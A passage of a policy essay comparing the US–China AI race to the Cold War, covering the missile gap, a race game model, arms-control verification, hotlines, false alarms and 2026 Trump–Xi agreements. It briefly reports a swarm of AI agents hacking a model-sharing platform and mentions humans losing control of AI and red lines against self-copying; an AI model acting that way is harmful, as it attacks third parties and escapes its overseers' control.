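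A lag of several months can support either side of the argument, depending on what one expects AI to do next. If progress continues at about its recent pace, the American lead is too short to exploit before China catches up. If AI starts to automate AI research, seven months is within the range that Aschenbrenner thought might be decisive.

The United States has a much bigger lead in computing power. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent. Kahl still thinks there may be no overall winner, because the two countries are on different paths. American companies lead in the most advanced models and in the chips and data centres behind them. Chinese companies are gaining in cheap models that spread around the world and in AI for factories,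 vehicles and robots. A lead in one area does not automatically carry over to the others. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" two-power world in which the United States competes with China for a long time but also has to work with it on shared dangers.

Ding's later work gives a reason to take China's path seriously. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through the whole economy than by inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, European scientists made many of the breakthroughs, but the United States overtook Britain because it trained many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use. The Soviet Union produced excellent science and the first satellite, but its factories stayed backward.

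People often use Ding's theory to calm fears of a race, and it counts against the idea of a single finish line. But it also implies that a country could have the best models and still lose the competition that matters. In 2023 Ding thought China was worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. The Chinese government has since made spreading AI its priority, and a writer in American Affairs warns American readers not to assume that China is just settling for second best.

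### Is China racing?

The strongest claim comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who writes in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". As evidence, he and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is close, that the top leadership has not made it a national target, and that there is no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They conclude that American companies are racing each other and using China to justify it.

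China's published plans mostly bear this out. The "AI+" programme of August 2025 sets targets of 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but does not mention AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that the five-year plan China adopted in March 2026 mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. The usual Chinese term also translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less suggestive of a machine that will take over the world. The article also notes that Beijing has made no concerted attempt to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would have to do.

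A government could be running a secret project that its public plans don't reveal. But such a project would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which are what China lacks most.

"Almost entirely" is still too strong. In October 2025, when setting out priorities for the new plan, the Communist Party's leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, and for China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI in industry. This is the language of a race, though one to apply AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, a large sum but far less than its American rivals spend.

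Some of the Cold War language is Chinese, too. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, urged the government to treat AGI as a new "two bombs, one satellite", the name for China's crash programme to build nuclear weapons and put a satellite in orbit. His proposal resembles the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project, which came more than a year later. But Zhu doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks an AGI must be able to act in the physical world. So does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Even if Beijing had followed Zhu's advice, it might have been pursuing a different goal from OpenAI's.

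Chinese officials reject the comparison. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. Xi Jinping told President Biden in November 2024 that "a new Cold War should not be fought and cannot be won". He was adapting a Cold War text, Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 joint statement on nuclear war. These objections serve Beijing's interests, since it wants export controls lifted and criticizes them as "Cold War mentality".

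Chinese scholars' views vary more than the official line suggests. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University agrees with many Americans that the world again has two dominant powers. But in a 2019 essay, *The Age of Uneasy Peace*, Yan expected alliances to shift from issue to issue and ideology to matter much less to the rivalry than it did in the Cold War.

On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI, but its government is probably not racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view and warn that China may feel forced to start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States already has.

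### The missile gap

Something like this happened after Sputnik. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 missiles able to reach the United States, against 70 American ones. Official estimates were lower, but intelligence analysts still thought the Soviet Union could have 500 within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and won.

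American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably smaller. The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in these missiles.

The build-up went ahead anyway. Kennedy had sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes early in 1961, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 in submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary throughout those years, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union responded to its inferiority by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, then building long-range ones as fast as it could. By 1972 it had about 1,500, the number Alsop had predicted for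 1962.

The Soviet Union would surely have built many of those missiles anyway, so the false alarm explains only part of the arms race. But by 1961 there were contracts, factories and campaign promises to protect, and the episode shows that correcting a mistaken estimate may not reverse the decisions based on it.

Estimates of Chinese AI are easier to check in one way, because anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese models. China's intentions and its companies' unreleased work are much harder to check.

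### A worked example

An invented example shows how fear alone can start a race. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each scores 4. If only one races, it scores 3, because it gains a lead but runs avoidable risks, and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 2.

Each country prefers to hold back if its rival does too, since 4 is better than 3. But a country that holds back gets 0 if its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Racing is the better choice once *p* is more than one third.

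| Chance that the rival races | Holding back | Racing, if racing alone scores 3 | Racing, if racing alone scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 33.3% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

If each government puts the chance that the other will race at 20 per cent, both hold back and score 4. If speeches, newspaper advertisements and think-tank reports raise that figure to 40 per cent on both sides, and nothing else changes, both race and score 2. Each then finds that it was right to be suspicious.

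This worry does not apply in the last column, where racing alone scores 5. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and calmer rhetoric would not help. A score of 5 means that the winner gets a decisive advantage, so much of the dispute about race rhetoric is about whether such an advantage exists. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, is "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage" and sees no clear end point to a race. Someone who agrees with Wang has good reason to worry about self-fulfilling fears, and much more reason than someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner.

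The score of 2 for a race in which both countries take part may be too high. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers, including losing and war. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. Governments in a hurry might also let AI make more military decisions, misjudge a balance of power that nobody can measure, or attack because they fear falling behind. Rendall and colleagues note, however, that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a nuclear war to prevent it.

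The new danger, in their view, is that humans lose control of AI altogether. A race leaves less time and money for safety research and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to share what they learn. Anyone who thinks a mutual race would probably end in human extinction should score it well below 0, and then holding back is better even if the rival is racing.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three groups that match these scores. The first expects that whichever country builds superintelligence first will dominate the rest, the second expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control, and the third expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the balance of power. People from different groups can agree on every fact about China and still disagree about whether to race.

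### What race talk has changed, and who gains

Race rhetoric has affected American policy, although its record is more mixed than its critics suggest. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how officials who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of AI in general came to worry about China in particular, which led to the chip controls. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2025 AI Action Plan gives the race as its reason for removing regulation.

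In other cases the rhetoric had less effect. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters cited China, but the Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1.

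The clearest recent test came in May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order was to set up a voluntary scheme for the government to see AI models before their release. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead: "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026)). Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that several chief executives could not attend. Within two weeks, Trump signed an order on the subject that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026)). Fear of China may have delayed the order and perhaps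 changed its wording, but it did not prevent it.

There is less evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line, on the race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one anecdote, but it fits the process in the worked example, in which talk in one country raises the other's estimate of *p*.

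Companies that sell to the armed forces or want fewer rules gain most obviously from the comparison. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI. In 2017, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI by warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

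But companies use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China in favour of tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". They can't both be right about how to beat China, so it makes more sense to examine each proposal than to accept or dismiss it because someone mentions the race. The critics have backers too. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the think-tank work behind the Biden administration's approach to China, as the article discloses.

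## Which Cold War safety measures could work for AI?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons do not depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some works borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals might behave. Others warn against repeating measures that failed, or copying ones that succeeded for reasons that do not apply to AI. A few revive ambitious ideas that governments once considered and that would otherwise sound absurd.

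Copying a measure outright is harder because AI has to meet the conditions that made the measure work. Those conditions are very strict for international control of a technology and fairly loose for a hotline.

### International control

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. Countries that broke the rules would face punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and insisted on keeping its veto.

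The order mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its mines and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and know-how. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December. Five days later, the UN commission voted for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

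Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, blame the failure on the worsening Cold War, worries about sovereignty, domestic politics and too much secrecy. They think secrecy damages a government's own deliberations as well as its rivals' trust, and that AI policy could suffer in the same way. But they find it encouraging that the bomb was enough of a shock for leaders to seriously discuss, between 1944 and 1951, giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. Another shock could briefly make radical proposals for AI respectable.

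Like the Baruch Plan, Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then offer China a deal depends on the weaker side trusting the stronger one. Aschenbrenner assumes that China would have to accept because it would know it had lost. But a country that far ahead could break its promise of non-interference whenever it liked, and Chinese leaders would know that. An offer would be easier to believe if it came earlier, while China still had something to bargain with.

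AI meets one condition for international control, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, much as uranium processing needed enormous plants. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, have revived the 1946 idea of international control partly because emerging technologies may need something as far-reaching. But the political conditions are missing. Governments would have to take AI away from some of the world's richest companies, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These conditions would probably change only after a disaster.

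### Treaties and breakout

The arms treaties of the 1970s and 1980s required less. Under SALT I, signed in 1972, the two superpowers froze their number of long-range missile launchers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, limited each side to 200 interceptors for shooting missiles down. Each country could see the other's silos, submarines and large radars by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors.

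The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Mobile missiles are easier to hide than fixed ones, so verifying the treaty required inspectors. They checked the destruction of 2,692 missiles, and an American team monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years.

Situational Awareness contains the best-known argument that treaties like these would fail for AI. Aschenbrenner writes that arms control in the 1980s was stable because it left each side with thousands of warheads. If both countries have 5,000 and one secretly builds 500 more, it gains little, because the other can still destroy it. But if both have none, a country that secretly builds 50 has a monopoly. The same danger arises when technology is changing quickly, since a small head start can turn into a large lead. Aschenbrenner thinks AI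 would resemble the case with no warheads. If a few months' lead were decisive, each country would be tempted to break out of the treaty with a secret crash programme, and would expect its rival to be tempted too.

This argument is good if a short lead would be decisive. But deterrence seems more likely to survive, in which case a country that cheated would gain better software and drones but not the power to disarm its rival. A treaty might then hold for the same reason SALT did.

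The argument also assumes that a cheat could stay hidden for long enough. People who design verification schemes reply that a treaty only has to make cheating slow and visible, so that others have time to respond. Negotiators used this standard in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep the country about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should record occasional snapshots of the models they train. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show that the snapshots came from the training run it had declared. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

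Such a scheme could probably catch a large secret data centre. It would be less effective against a country that withdrew from the treaty, because the country could restart idle chips within hours, whereas it would need months or years to replace plutonium it had given up. A treaty would therefore have to limit how many chips each country had in one place, as well as how it used them.

Better algorithms are another way around a limit on chips. SALT I restricted launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms. If that is right, a fixed limit on chips would allow more capable AI every year, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

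Inspection can also reveal too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is so rare. A country will accept inspectors only if they can see enough to catch cheating without learning enough to help an attacker. Satellites met this condition well for missile silos. For AI, an inspector who saw enough to rule out secret training might also learn how a rival's best model works, and a list of data centres would show an attacker where to carry out the kind of sabotage that MAIM envisages. Shavit's scheme tries to avoid revealing too much by having chips record a model's digital fingerprint, which nobody could use to reconstruct the model. There is a precedent at the Soviet missile factory, where the Americans X-rayed only part of each missile canister, enough to tell a permitted missile from a banned one.

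The engineering problems may be solvable, but governments lack a shared idea of what they would be trying to stabilise. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers can say what "AI stability" means and why restraint would benefit them all.

### Hotlines and incidents at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow took hours. Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that he was withdrawing the missiles, partly to save time. The two governments opened a hotline the following August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because officials thought written messages were harder to misunderstand. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were going to help the ship,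 not to join the war.

A hotline needs rules about when to use it. Under a 1971 agreement, each government had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. It also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they might create such a risk. From 1988, each country staffed a notification centre around the clock.

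The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 addressed years of harassment between American and Soviet warships. In May 1967, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set out signals for dangerous manoeuvres, and required naval officers to meet every year to review complaints. Although it did not limit either side's fleet, serious incidents became much rarer afterwards.

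In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed adapting a Cold War measure to AI through an agreement on how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave near another country's forces. This is one of the more promising ideas to come out of the analogy, because officers can see how a drone behaves without inspecting its software, just as they could see a destroyer cutting across their bow. But countries would have to program their drones to follow the rules, and an odd manoeuvre is harder to explain over the radio when there is no crew aboard.

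AI could also make a hotline more useful. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone knows what has happened. A hotline would let the first government say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

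Chinese officials might not answer a hotline in a crisis. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Chinese officials also refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says this is because nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response. She says that "may take days if not longer", but an exchange between automated cyber systems could be over in minutes.

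A new AI hotline would therefore need officials in Beijing with the authority to say "we are looking into it" before the leadership has met. This asks much less of China than limiting its AI would, but Beijing has not given officials that authority on the existing hotlines.

### False alarms and human control

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off before officers established that radars and satellites had detected nothing. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than a dollar made the displays show constantly changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and officers again checked the sensors, which had detected no missiles.

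The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was more dangerous, because the error was in the satellite system itself. Sunlight reflected off clouds had registered as rocket exhaust, and the system reported first one and then four more missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had no quick way to check. He distrusted the new system and reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction.

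The humans did different things in these cases, which people often cite as proof that humans must stay in control. The American officers followed a procedure, comparing one source with another, and a well-designed computer could do the same. Petrov drew on general knowledge about how wars start, which the warning system did not have. A modern AI model has a great deal of such knowledge, so it is no longer obvious that a machine would have misjudged the warning. People can also easily overlook cases in which humans were wrong. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

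The best reason to keep humans in control is that they can supply a second, partly independent judgement. To do that, they need time, other sources of information and permission to doubt the machine. An officer who has two minutes and sees only an AI system's summary is formally in control, but could not do what Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a missile warning to be a false alarm.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House text, quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This was an easy promise to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither can check that the other is keeping its word. The promise also covers only the final decision, not the warning systems, which gave false alarms in 1979,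 1980 and 1983. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

### Talks between scientists

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences that followed gave Soviet and American scientists somewhere to try out ideas without committing their governments. At the 1962 meeting they proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could reduce the number of inspections needed to detect secret nuclear tests. Khrushchev accepted a version of the idea, but the two governments could not agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

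American participants also tried to convince their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument when McNamara made it in 1967, but five years later Moscow signed the ABM Treaty. Pugwash's influence on that decision is hard to judge, because Moscow also had other reasons to sign. Defences were expensive, and the Americans were building their own.

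Pugwash depended on scientists who understood the weapons and whose governments listened to them. AI partly meets this condition. American and Chinese researchers read each other's papers, and in March 2024 prominent scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. But many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for companies that would not want them to discuss the details with a competitor.

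The same problem affects cooperation on safety technology. In 1962 American officials publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt them. Explaining the idea of a lock revealed little sensitive information. Jeffrey Ding, in another study that Hatz reviews, found that more complex safety technologies are harder to share because each side has to reveal such information, which takes a lot of trust. By that reasoning, the United States and China could share general methods for testing AI models fairly easily, but not the results.

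Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which participants do not formally represent their governments. AsiaOne reports that two participants published proposals in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang, who also proposed the hotline, wants to ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the term for different practices. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but officials discussed two of the subjects in talks that month.

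### What Trump and Xi agreed

In New York on 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later and agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

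The two governments have described the results differently. The American wording on the September agreements comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the American wording for November comes from a television interview with Bessent reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the government statement that Lonergan quotes, the foreign ministry's summary in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

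| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits | Continued dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and joint efforts to prevent "misuse and abuse" |
| Incidents (September) | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and no autonomy for "major military actions" | Xi's call for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

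The accounts match on the dialogue and the channel, but the only evidence of a specific agreement on military decisions is what Bessent said the next day. Xinhua reported Xi's general remark about human control, but no military rule. Bessent's description is also ambiguous, because a drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without human involvement would break a rule about "any military decisions" but perhaps not one about "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the rule would work.

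If both governments accept such a rule, it would be broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and harder to keep. China's state security minister wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

Lonergan calls the September agreements confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they don't limit anyone's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement. This makes them weaker than SALT but much easier to agree on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the channel requires only that the two countries acknowledge they are both vulnerable, not that they trust each other.

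The channel still lacks most of what made the Cold War versions useful. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The 1971 agreement named the incidents that required a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department already handles AI, while responsibility in Washington is spread across several agencies.

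The plan also leaves out private companies, as Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok. The American and Soviet governments controlled their own nuclear weapons and could expect to hear quickly about an accident. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the target had been a Chinese bank, the US government could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had noticed and told Washington. Requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own government within hours would probably improve the channel more than another summit would.

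Before Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has published results from the dialogue. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, which could matter as much as the AI channel if an incident involved weapons.

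Nuclear talks have restarted too. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set out no steps towards limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept a cap while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, far more than it has.

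China has abandoned similar talks before. It met the United States once on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, and then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The AI talks have survived one similar test, when the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
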